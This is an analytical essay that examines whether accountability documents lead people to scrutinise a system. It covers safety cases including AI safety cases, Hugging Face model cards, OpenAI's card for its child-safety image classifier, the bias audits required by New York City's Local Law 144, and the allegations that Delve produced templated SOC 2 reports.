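The authors revise the argument after each round of criticism and record any doubts they cannot resolve.

Small doubts about the parts of a safety case quickly add up. If a claim depends on *n* independent parts, each true with probability *p*, the probability that they all hold is *pⁿ*. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of a cybersecurity safety case and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each part. A real safety case has many more parts, and 40% of the hazards in the Nimrod's were still open.

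The evidence that opposing reviewers help is mostly anecdotal. The paper's best example is a missile defence system whose outside reviewers discovered that it could launch by accident. The Nimrod is a partial counterexample, since its outside adviser approved the work unread. Asking for a written list of objections, with the author's answer to each, would make it harder to approve work unread than asking for a signature does.

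Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, worry more about timing. They argue that most work on AI safety cases aims to justify releasing a model that already exists, which could lead to "paper safety", Haddon-Cave's term for documents that reassure people at the expense of real safety. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests before release are only part of the argument. Kelly had warned of the "apologetic" safety case, written when redesign is already too expensive, so the author can only make excuses for the existing design. The Nimrod's safety case was written some 30 years after the aircraft was designed.

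Feakins and colleagues therefore want AI developers to start before training, keep a log of hazards and record how each one changed the training data or the safeguards. They acknowledge that existing AI safety cases rest on rigorous tests and are not meant as rubber stamps. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That is a fair description of the ideal, but Greenblatt is worried about what people will do in practice. The Nimrod safety case took the place of analysis even though the people who wrote it had four years to collect evidence.

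They are less persuasive when they criticise a proposal to review a "risk case" alongside each AI safety case, on the grounds that the MOD considered risk cases and rejected them. According to Atherton's list, the MOD rejected a new name for the existing document. It did not test whether a second document, written by someone trying to show that the system is dangerous, would reveal what was missing from the first.

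## Model cards on Hugging Face: what is written and what readers do with it

A model card on the model-sharing website Hugging Face doesn't need anyone's approval, unlike the Nimrod safety case, which three organisations approved. The site hosts more than two million models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. Hugging Face provides a template that follows the format Mitchell and colleagues proposed, but a developer can upload a model with a detailed card, a few lines or no card.

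### Which sections developers fill in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The study used keywords in the cards' headings and text to identify which of the standard sections each card contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
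|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model but left out how well it worked and where it failed, which a sceptical reader would want to know first. The share of cards with a limitations section was falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week, while the share with a training section was rising by 0.2. Newcomers may explain part of this shift, since the number of models was doubling every 22 weeks.

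Even completed sections often contained little information. In the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not for production use. Such a disclaimer shifts responsibility to the user without identifying a fault, though about half of these sections also discussed specific weaknesses in the model or its data. Developers who reported test results tended to give one figure for the whole test set, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted.

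Software generated about 85% of the environmental impact sections. Some training tools record carbon emissions and add them to the card automatically. This puts a real measurement in the card with no effort from the developer, but it works only for things a computer can log during training, and a person still has to look for the model's failures.

More recent studies found similar gaps. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with a list of 43 things a card should cover, drawn mostly from 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Earlier researchers had praised five of the cards, and the other five were for models that were trending in early 2025. All ten explained the training or test data and the results, but only six assessed the risks of using the model. Seventeen of the guidelines recommend that developers explain how they protect the privacy of people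 in the data, but none of the ten cards included this. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common any gap is, but if anything, the sample should make the site's cards look better than they are, because half of those chosen had been praised.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. All but two had a card, and 75.2% of the models had some safety-specific content. But the researchers identified that content by searching for keywords, so the figure includes vague warnings as well as test results. They found many warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the developer had tested the model or what had gone wrong, so readers could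 not repeat the tests.

Developers also seldom disclosed whether they had trained a model on another model's outputs, from which it might have inherited unsafe behaviour. Only 21.2% of the models came with an acceptable use policy. Alibaba has one for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the 500, but the cards don't mention it. A reader who relied on the cards would wrongly conclude that Alibaba had set no limits on their use.

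Liang and colleagues found that the 100 most downloaded models had much longer cards, at 521 words against an average of 191. Within the top 500, however, Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between downloads and how much safety and governance information a card contained (*R*² below 0.01). The company that made the model mattered far more. Meta's and Google's cards, for instance, covered more of the safety topics than Qwen's did. If users were pressing developers for safety information, the most popular models' cards should have contained more of it.

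### The download experiment

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a fuller card changes what users do. They picked 42 fairly popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee who co-authored the paper wrote a new card for each. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded 26 of them in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later.

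They compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. For comparison, they did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. Because some models are far more popular than others, they divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average. The estimated effect of a new card was then

effect = (change for models with new cards) − (change for comparison models).

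The new cards made no visible difference to downloads in the first batch, which had 26 of the 42 models. Downloads there rose by 2.2% (95% confidence interval −1.5% to 5.9%), while those of the comparison models rose by 2.4%. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change among the comparison models.

The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is unconvincing, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and would have affected the comparison models too. With so few models, chance could account for much of the difference. The experiment is best read as weak evidence that fuller cards increase use.

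The rise in downloads is not evidence that anyone checked the cards. A longer card might help people find a suitable model or show them how to run it. It might also reassure them, which would be closer to closing inquiry, but download counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. Forty minutes leaves little time to test a model, so the new cards probably collected what was already known. If so, more people started using the second batch of models although nobody had learned anything new about their safety. A card that worked as Mitchell and colleagues intended might even reduce downloads, by showing some people that the model was wrong for their purpose. A better test would be to count the questions and error reports that users post about each model before and after it gets a new card.

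For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues showed ten specialists the Hugging Face card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. All ten doubted that an analyst without training in machine learning would understand the card or know what to do with it. The researchers then built a version that let readers type in their own sentences, see how the model classified them and dispute the result. Of 20 analysts without such training, 18 found this version easier to read and understand. The researchers wanted to encourage "productive skepticism", in which readers look for a model's weaknesses themselves. In an earlier trial of the designs, one specialist at first thought the model did well on a particular group, then changed their mind after noticing how few examples the score was based on, which a card that gave only the score would not have shown.

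### What lawyers and campaigners can do with a card

People who want to hold a developer to account read documentation for different reasons from people choosing a model to use. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people from the first group between July and October 2023 for *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* Thirteen worked in civil society organisations and six in law or regulation, and all but three were in the United States. Each chose a type of document, such as a model card or one of Meta's system cards, and thought aloud while reading a real example.

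The interviewees had many questions. A researcher reading Meta's system card for the Instagram feed noticed that it gave only some of the rules for ranking posts. Suspecting that Meta had picked harmless ones, the researcher wanted the full list to work out whom each rule might hurt. A lawyer complained that a card for a face recognition model "divorces the conversation from the uses of the model". Others wanted to know who had decided what problem a model should solve, or how much its data labellers had earned. One worried that cards encourage people to think of harm only as inaccuracy, and said that "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better".

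The documents did not help the interviewees get answers or change anything. Several said that transparency alone rarely repairs harm. One was unsure what anybody does with the information once it is public, and described looking at a disclosure and "not caring about it because it's there". This is a first-hand description of a document closing an inquiry, but it comes from only one interview.

Interviewees also suspected that companies publish these documents for their least controversial models, drawing researchers' attention away from the others. They thought company lawyers would object to documenting a known harm in case it created liability. Another suggestion was that the documents help companies "head off stronger regulation". Interviews with outsiders cannot establish companies' motives. The study may understate the distrust, because the researchers worked at Microsoft and some people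 refused on moral grounds to take part in Microsoft-funded research. But the interviewers set aside an hour and asked for criticism, so participants probably raised more questions than they would have at work.

### OpenAI's card for its child-safety classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card that includes unflattering results, which companies are not expected to publish. The card covers a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. Platforms can recognise known images by comparing uploads with a database of digital fingerprints, but they need a classifier to find new ones. Only a few such classifiers are in wide use, and their makers had not published cards for them.

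In April 2026, five outside researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the original model card proposal, called for model cards for child-safety classifiers. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) reports that they blamed the lack of cards on a "tragedy of first movers". Testing is difficult and the law restricts access to the images, so no company wanted to publish first.

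OpenAI's card reports two standard measures:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged images that really are abuse material.
- **Recall** is the share of all the abuse images that the classifier flags.

A platform can catch more abuse by lowering the score at which it flags an image, but its reviewers will then have to look at more innocent pictures. It needs to know how many abusive and innocent images each threshold would flag to choose a sensible one and decide how many reviewers to employ.

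The card also explains why precision can be very different on real traffic than on a test set. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent images. More than 99% of its flags will be correct on a test set in which half the images show abuse, but only about 8% will be correct on a platform where one image in 10,000 does. A buyer who saw only the test-set figure would badly underestimate the work for reviewers.

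OpenAI therefore also tested the classifier on images its users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, roughly doubling precision. One early partner, fal, reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material.

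The card's most troubling figures are its detection rates by race. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. It therefore missed images of Black children 2.5 to 4 times as often. ROOST adds that the card reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children and states that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video.

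Eight days after publication, Mitchell and four co-authors responded in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that for the first time they had the information needed to use such a system as effectively as possible. With it, organisations could set thresholds and decide when to involve a human reviewer, and researchers could see which weaknesses most needed work. They credited OpenAI with revealing the racial gap but said it should investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. They asked other providers to look for similar gaps, which outsiders cannot currently see because those companies publish no cards. They also criticised the card's use of US racial categories, which do not measure physical appearance.

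One of the authors, Camille François, was not independent of the launch, because François works at ROOST, which had connected the classifier to its free review software in time for the release. But the authors' request that OpenAI explain and fix the gap is specific, and they could not have made it without the card.

OpenAI's customers would have struggled to discover the gap. A platform can measure precision by reviewing the images the classifier flags. To measure recall, it would also have to find the abuse images the classifier missed, and compare them by race. That takes a large set of labelled images, and possessing abuse images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI had access to such a set through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of this material.

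For the same reason, most outsiders cannot check the 61.3% figure or confirm a later claim that OpenAI has improved it. The card calls for shared, independent testing of these classifiers, and ROOST has begun research into their accuracy. Rodriguez and colleagues say greater transparency has reduced racial bias in image recognition. Crisan and colleagues cite similar evidence that public audits reduced bias at the companies they targeted, compared with other companies. The child-safety classifiers have not yet had such an audit.

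## New York City's hiring-algorithm audits: published results and missing ones

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have some of their hiring software independently audited for bias and to publish the results (City of New York, *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2021). *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the first large study of whether employers complied, describes the city as the first jurisdiction to order bias audits of commercial algorithms.

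The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning or statistics to score, rank or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, software meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached.

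An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor to test it every year and must post a summary of the latest audit on its website. It must also notify applicants in New York that it uses the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out" by requesting a different selection process, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer can refuse unless another law requires it to offer one, for instance to a disabled applicant. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which also handles debt collection and hotel fees, among other matters, enforces the law.

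### How an audit measures bias

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = (group's selection rate) ÷ (selection rate of the most selected group)

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. A hiring tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

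That result is exactly at the threshold of the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination claim under other laws.

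When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this can miss bias elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The women's impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity, yet an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, an auditing firm that has an interest in more elaborate audits, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

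Missing data can matter even more, since many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose 20 more people had applied in the first example without giving their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If the tool advanced all 20 women, the ratio would rise to 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues found missing race or sex data in 83% of audits. They calculated the same kind of range for published ratios and found that 70% could be below 0.8 in the worst case, an extreme assumption that puts every unidentified applicant in a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%.

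The required calculations cover race, sex and combinations of the two, but not age, disability or pregnancy. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. They also don't have to examine whether a high score predicts good work or how recruiters use the scores.

An audit may not describe the employer that posts it. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much came from the employer posting the audit. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results couldn't show how the tool treats real people.

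### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents as a job seeker would. The researchers listed employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates, added others, including leading internship providers, and drew a random sample of 391 employers. After an hour of training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites. They searched between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after the law took effect.

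| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students found the search frustrating because a report might be in a page footer, a careers FAQ or a downloadable file. They were told to record anything that might be relevant, and only 31% of the possible audit reports they recorded were actually audit reports.

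The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use hiring algorithms, and others may have judged for themselves that the law doesn't cover the way they use them. For example, a company that gives a software score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and interviews and experience 30% each, needs an audit. If a second company buys the same software but gives the score and the interview equal weight, it doesn't. An outsider cannot see the weights, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge the company's account of them.

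Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can confirm that some employers have complied but cannot show that any particular employer has failed to comply. They list further explanations for a missing document. An employer may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have sent its notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. It may also have received a bad audit result and kept it private.

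The employers' replies show how much the law's reach depends on the definition. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed them on the researchers' behalf, and 23 of the 26 that responded said the law did not apply to them. According to ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, several clients of a lawyer named White set their audits aside after the city narrowed the definition in April 2023, reasoning that people were sufficiently involved in their decisions.

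There is also some evidence that employers withheld unfavourable audits. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Yet only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the Cornell team collected were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. One employer had removed its report before the search began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not respond when the researchers asked about this, and it may have removed the report only because it had stopped using the tool.

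An employer could save money by keeping a bad audit result private. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year, while a federal discrimination case could cost much more. Publishing the audit would give the plaintiffs in such a case evidence. Unlike the untrustworthy websites that paid for trust seals, employers with the worst results have a reason not to publish them.

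Gerchick and colleagues kept looking until November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, 53% of which included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is less at odds with the Cornell result than it seems, because a single low ratio puts an audit in that 53%. The reports show that employers publish some unfavourable numbers, but we can't tell from them how the published audits compare with unpublished ones.

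### How the city checked

The department relied mainly on complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task. Mayuga reported few complaints and promised an "education-first approach".

Six months later, in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, concluding that enforcement was ineffective. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time. To test one likely reason, the state's auditors called the city's 311 helpline with complaints of their own. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. In *NY State Audits Local Law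 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to complain to the employer allegedly breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which performs bias audits under the law and could gain from stricter enforcement.

Even a working helpline would have limited value, because applicants who never receive a notice have little reason to suspect that software made the decision. The employers that disclose least are therefore the least likely to attract complaints.

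The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. The violations are unproven, and one company may account for several, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help, although an arrangement for such help existed.

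In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, consult the technology office, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, and interview employers or watch demonstrations of their tools.

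The department rejected proposals to find out why so few people complained, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, and to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. These refusals undermine its claim about non-compliance. Few complaints and one problem in 32 companies are reassuring only if the helpline works and the reviewers can recognise a violation, and the state had just found fault with both. Sources also disagree about the department's powers. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law does not let it investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that it may do so and rarely has.

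The department became more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, told the council in May that the department had a record 561 authorised posts, though only 409 were filled. He listed cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, a storage company and a solar firm, but none under Local Law 144. His testimony in March did not mention the law either.

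Lawyers nevertheless expect more enforcement. In August, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers that limited enforcement does not mean low risk. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) named algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

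### Is this audit-washing?

Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) argues that an audit without clear standards can give false assurance and so protect the practice it was supposed to expose. Whether it does depends on who conducts the audit, what they examine, which standard they apply and what happens afterwards. Local Law 144 covers some of these points better than others.

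| Question | Answer under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|
| Who audits? | A firm with no financial stake in the outcome, which the employer hires |
| What do they examine? | Selection or scoring rates by race and sex, sometimes in other employers' data |
| Against which standard? | A set formula with no pass mark |
| With what consequence? | None for a poor ratio; a fine for failing to audit, publish or notify, if the city pursues it |

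Some companies used the audits as Goodman and Tréhu feared. Gerchick and colleagues quote a software vendor as writing that its audit had made sure its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even where it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. When the law took effect, some news outlets also reported that companies would have to prove their software was free from bias, which the law has never required.

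Many of the reports are poor advertising, however, because they are mostly tables with little explanation. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the 13 different reports they collected would help an applicant decide whether to apply. One employer posted an audit below a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool. Nobody has measured whether applicants or officials trust an employer more after seeing such a document, so the evidence for audit-washing is good on what some companies claimed but weak on whether anyone believed them.

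Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that New York City's rules don't settle whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. The rules also largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. These gaps matter because employers usually rent their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can normally inspect the vendor's model or training data. Auditors also disagreed about how to apply the formula for comparing groups. Each group is compared with the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined contained at least one that did, because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison.

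*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who conduct audits under the law, proposes supplementing the ratios with criteria for how a company governs the tool and assesses the risks. Such criteria would give a reader more to question, but they also produce the kind of evidence about process that, according to Haddon-Cave, auditors of military safety cases accepted too easily.

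A pass mark would give bad audit results a consequence they now lack, and Wright and colleagues suggest that even an arbitrary one could be an improvement. On its own, though, it would give employers another reason to hide bad results. Wright and colleagues discuss protecting employers from liability for what they disclose, which would weaken that motive but could deprive rejected applicants of evidence. Their main proposal avoids this trade-off by having the law cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Two companies using the same software would then have the same duties.

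### Something to count

Almost all of this criticism depends on the documents the law produced. Before the law, outsiders had no collection of impact ratios to examine and no duty to hold employers to. Gerchick and colleagues put the results of all 116 audits into a public dataset, which let them compare tools, auditors and years. They noticed, for instance, that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted what seemed to be results from the same analyses of tools from one vendor, HireVue. The pooling rule may allow this, but someone reading a single report would not have noticed the overlap.

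The 32 companies that the department reviewed came from lists published by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, where Gerchick works. The state's auditors then reviewed the same companies, and their findings led the department to promise changes. Published documents did open an inquiry here, although it took two groups of researchers and a second government body. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding the audit reports, partly because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They recommend a public repository, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old audits.

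The law may have changed some employers' behaviour too. One told the Cornell team that it used hiring algorithms elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others avoiding the tools even though the city had taken no enforcement action. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because human recruiters also discriminate and nobody has to publish impact ratios for their decisions.

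The missing audits proved less useful than the published ones. They drew attention to how few employers had published anything but gave officials no list of companies to investigate. The department's review covered only companies that had posted an audit, so an employer that posted nothing had less to fear from it than one that had tried to comply. A central repository would not fix this by itself. The city could also require every large employer to state whether it uses software to score or rank applicants and to explain any exemption it claims. A former recruiter, a software vendor or an investigator could then contradict a false statement.

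## The Delve allegations: security attestations and the buyers who relied on them

Researchers could compare New York's hiring audits because the law makes employers post them. Companies that sell software to other businesses also pay for audits of how well they protect customers' data, but they show the results only to selected readers. In March 2026, a group of anonymous former customers accused Delve, a start-up that prepares companies for these audits, of producing hundreds of audit reports from one template. Delve denies faking anything. The group could compare the reports only because Delve had accidentally left drafts publicly accessible online.

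### What a SOC 2 report attests

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is the report American business customers most often request from software vendors. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, sets the rules. An auditor examines the measures, or "controls", that a company uses to protect the data it handles. The report can cover any combination of five categories: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether the system processes data correctly.

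A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Suppose a company promises to cut off departing employees' access within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor might check that the company has a procedure for this. For a Type II report, the auditor would also pick some people who left during the period and check when they lost access.

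State laws require a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) to sign the report. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, said in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) that the report offers as much assurance as a financial audit but is not a certification, because no two companies have the same controls. The company being examined hires and pays the auditor. It also writes the description of its own systems and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor is supposed to write the tests, the results and the overall opinion.

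According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026), only people who know enough about the company's system and services to understand the finished report may use it. Secrecy also protects the company, since a report may contain network diagrams that would help an intruder.

Buyers use SOC reports to decide whether to start or continue doing business with a vendor, as KPMG's *Beyond compliance* notes. Many do no further checks. Once the report arrives, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on", Chio (2026) wrote in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*. Chio runs a company that sells vendor-assessment software, so he has a commercial interest in buyers checking vendors more thoroughly.

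### The allegations and Delve's denial

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 and promised to use AI to get companies through audits in days. By July 2025, investors valued it at $300 million. That December, an unidentified sender emailed hundreds of Delve's clients, saying that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports was publicly accessible and that Delve had written the reports itself. Kaushik told clients that the claims were false and their reports were valid, but he confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports.

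Some of the clients pooled what they knew and obtained copies of the drafts. They published their analysis in *Delve* on 19 March 2026, under the name DeepDelver (2026). The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, of which 493 shared an oddly worded sentence about security software. In most of the reports, the client had supplied only a signature, two or three paragraphs about the company, a network diagram and a chart of key roles.

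Delve responded within days. It attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Infinity Compliance quotes it as saying, "We have never signed an audit report". Delve later said its templates were only starting points, according to UDLAP, a Mexican university that summarized TechCrunch's reporting.

| Allegation | DeepDelver's evidence | Delve's answer |
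|---|---|---|
| The reports came from one template | 493 of 494 contain the same sentence | The industry commonly uses templates |
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance | Drafts that clients had not yet filled in already contained test results and an opinion | Independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports |
| Delve supplied invented evidence | Its software offered ready-made minutes for board meetings that never took place | Its documents are starting points |

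The shared sentence is good evidence of a template, and anyone can repeat the search on the copies DeepDelver posted. But a template alone is not fraud, and many honest audits probably reuse wording. The identical test results are harder to explain. In all 259 Type II reports, the auditor concluded that no security incident had been reported, no key employee had changed role and no customer had left. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word in every report.

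Some of the leaked files were tests or duplicates, so there were fewer companies than reports. Suppose only 200 of the Type II reports belonged to real companies, and each company had a 5% chance of losing a customer during the period. If the losses were independent, the probability that no company lost a customer would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500.

DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports to check whether the auditor had corrected the drafts after looking at the evidence, as Delve could claim. DeepDelver found that the auditor had only added a digital signature. This doesn't show what the auditor examined before signing, but an auditor who had asked 200 companies about lost customers should have had to change the wording for some of them.

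### What has happened since

Inc. reports that several clients, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced that they were moving to Delve's competitors. Simplify's *Delve Technologies* adds that LiteLLM, another AI software company, said it would repeat its certification with a competitor and find its own independent auditor. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its programme, though Kocalar described this as "parting ways".

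On 3 April the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with screenshots and data taken out of context. By the next day he had also admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its standards. According to UDLAP's summary, the company was dropping substandard audit firms and offering clients free new audits. Delve had accepted that some auditors in its network were not good enough, but not that it had written their conclusions.

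In late May, Chio noted that the allegations remained unproven, and it is unclear whether any court or regulator has since ruled on the central claims. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action but names no court. Delve's clients may also have legal problems. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable, and Chio says at least one public company reportedly cited a Delve report in its filings with the US financial regulator.

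### Why readers did not raise the alarm

A buyer normally sees the report of the vendor it is considering and has no right to see anyone else's. A large company that bought from two of Delve's clients could have held both reports, but the duplicated text was still easy to miss because longer names and bigger logos pushed it onto different pages. DeepDelver had to search for matching phrases to find it.

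A buyer could have found some of the faults in a single report, so secrecy doesn't explain everything. According to DeepDelver, the opening pages of the Type II reports signed by Delve's usual auditor listed all five categories as covered, but the tests covered only security. Every report also listed insurance against cyberattacks as a control, with a result saying the auditor could not test it because there had been no cyber incidents. But an auditor can check whether a company has insurance without there having been an incident. If hundreds of buyers had read these reports closely, some would probably have asked about this.

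DeepDelver's account of selling software with a Delve report suggests that many buyers did not read these reports. Quite a few large customers never looked at the report and would "just tick some internal box". Others were much stricter and sent the seller security questionnaires. Delve's software answered about 70% of the questions using the seller's policies, which Delve had also written, so these buyers received the same false claims again. One was that the seller had undergone a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system.

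Some buyers then asked for the penetration test report itself, which did not exist. The seller could not answer honestly without risking the sale, and lost several deals while customers waited. Those buyers had protected themselves but had no particular reason to warn anyone else. This is one anonymous company's experience, so we can't infer from it how many buyers asked for the report and how many did not.

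Delve's clients knew more than any buyer, since they had clicked "accept" on minutes of meetings they never held, but they also had more to lose by speaking. The DeepDelver author's company had doubts from the start, but Delve kept naming well-known clients who had passed the same process, and the company trusted Delve. When it later realised that it was giving customers false answers, it stayed quiet to save its deals. It had spent about four hours on compliance, plus two per employee, and doing the work properly afterwards took more than 200 hours.

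Delve's clients also had public "trust pages" listing their security controls, which anyone could compare. After the leak gave it a reason to look, DeepDelver examined 322 pages for clients with only SOC 2 and found the same 51 controls on 321 of them. The match was less suspicious than identical test results would have been, because companies working towards the same standard need similar controls. A client, unlike an outsider, could see that the page showed every control as complete before the company had done any work.

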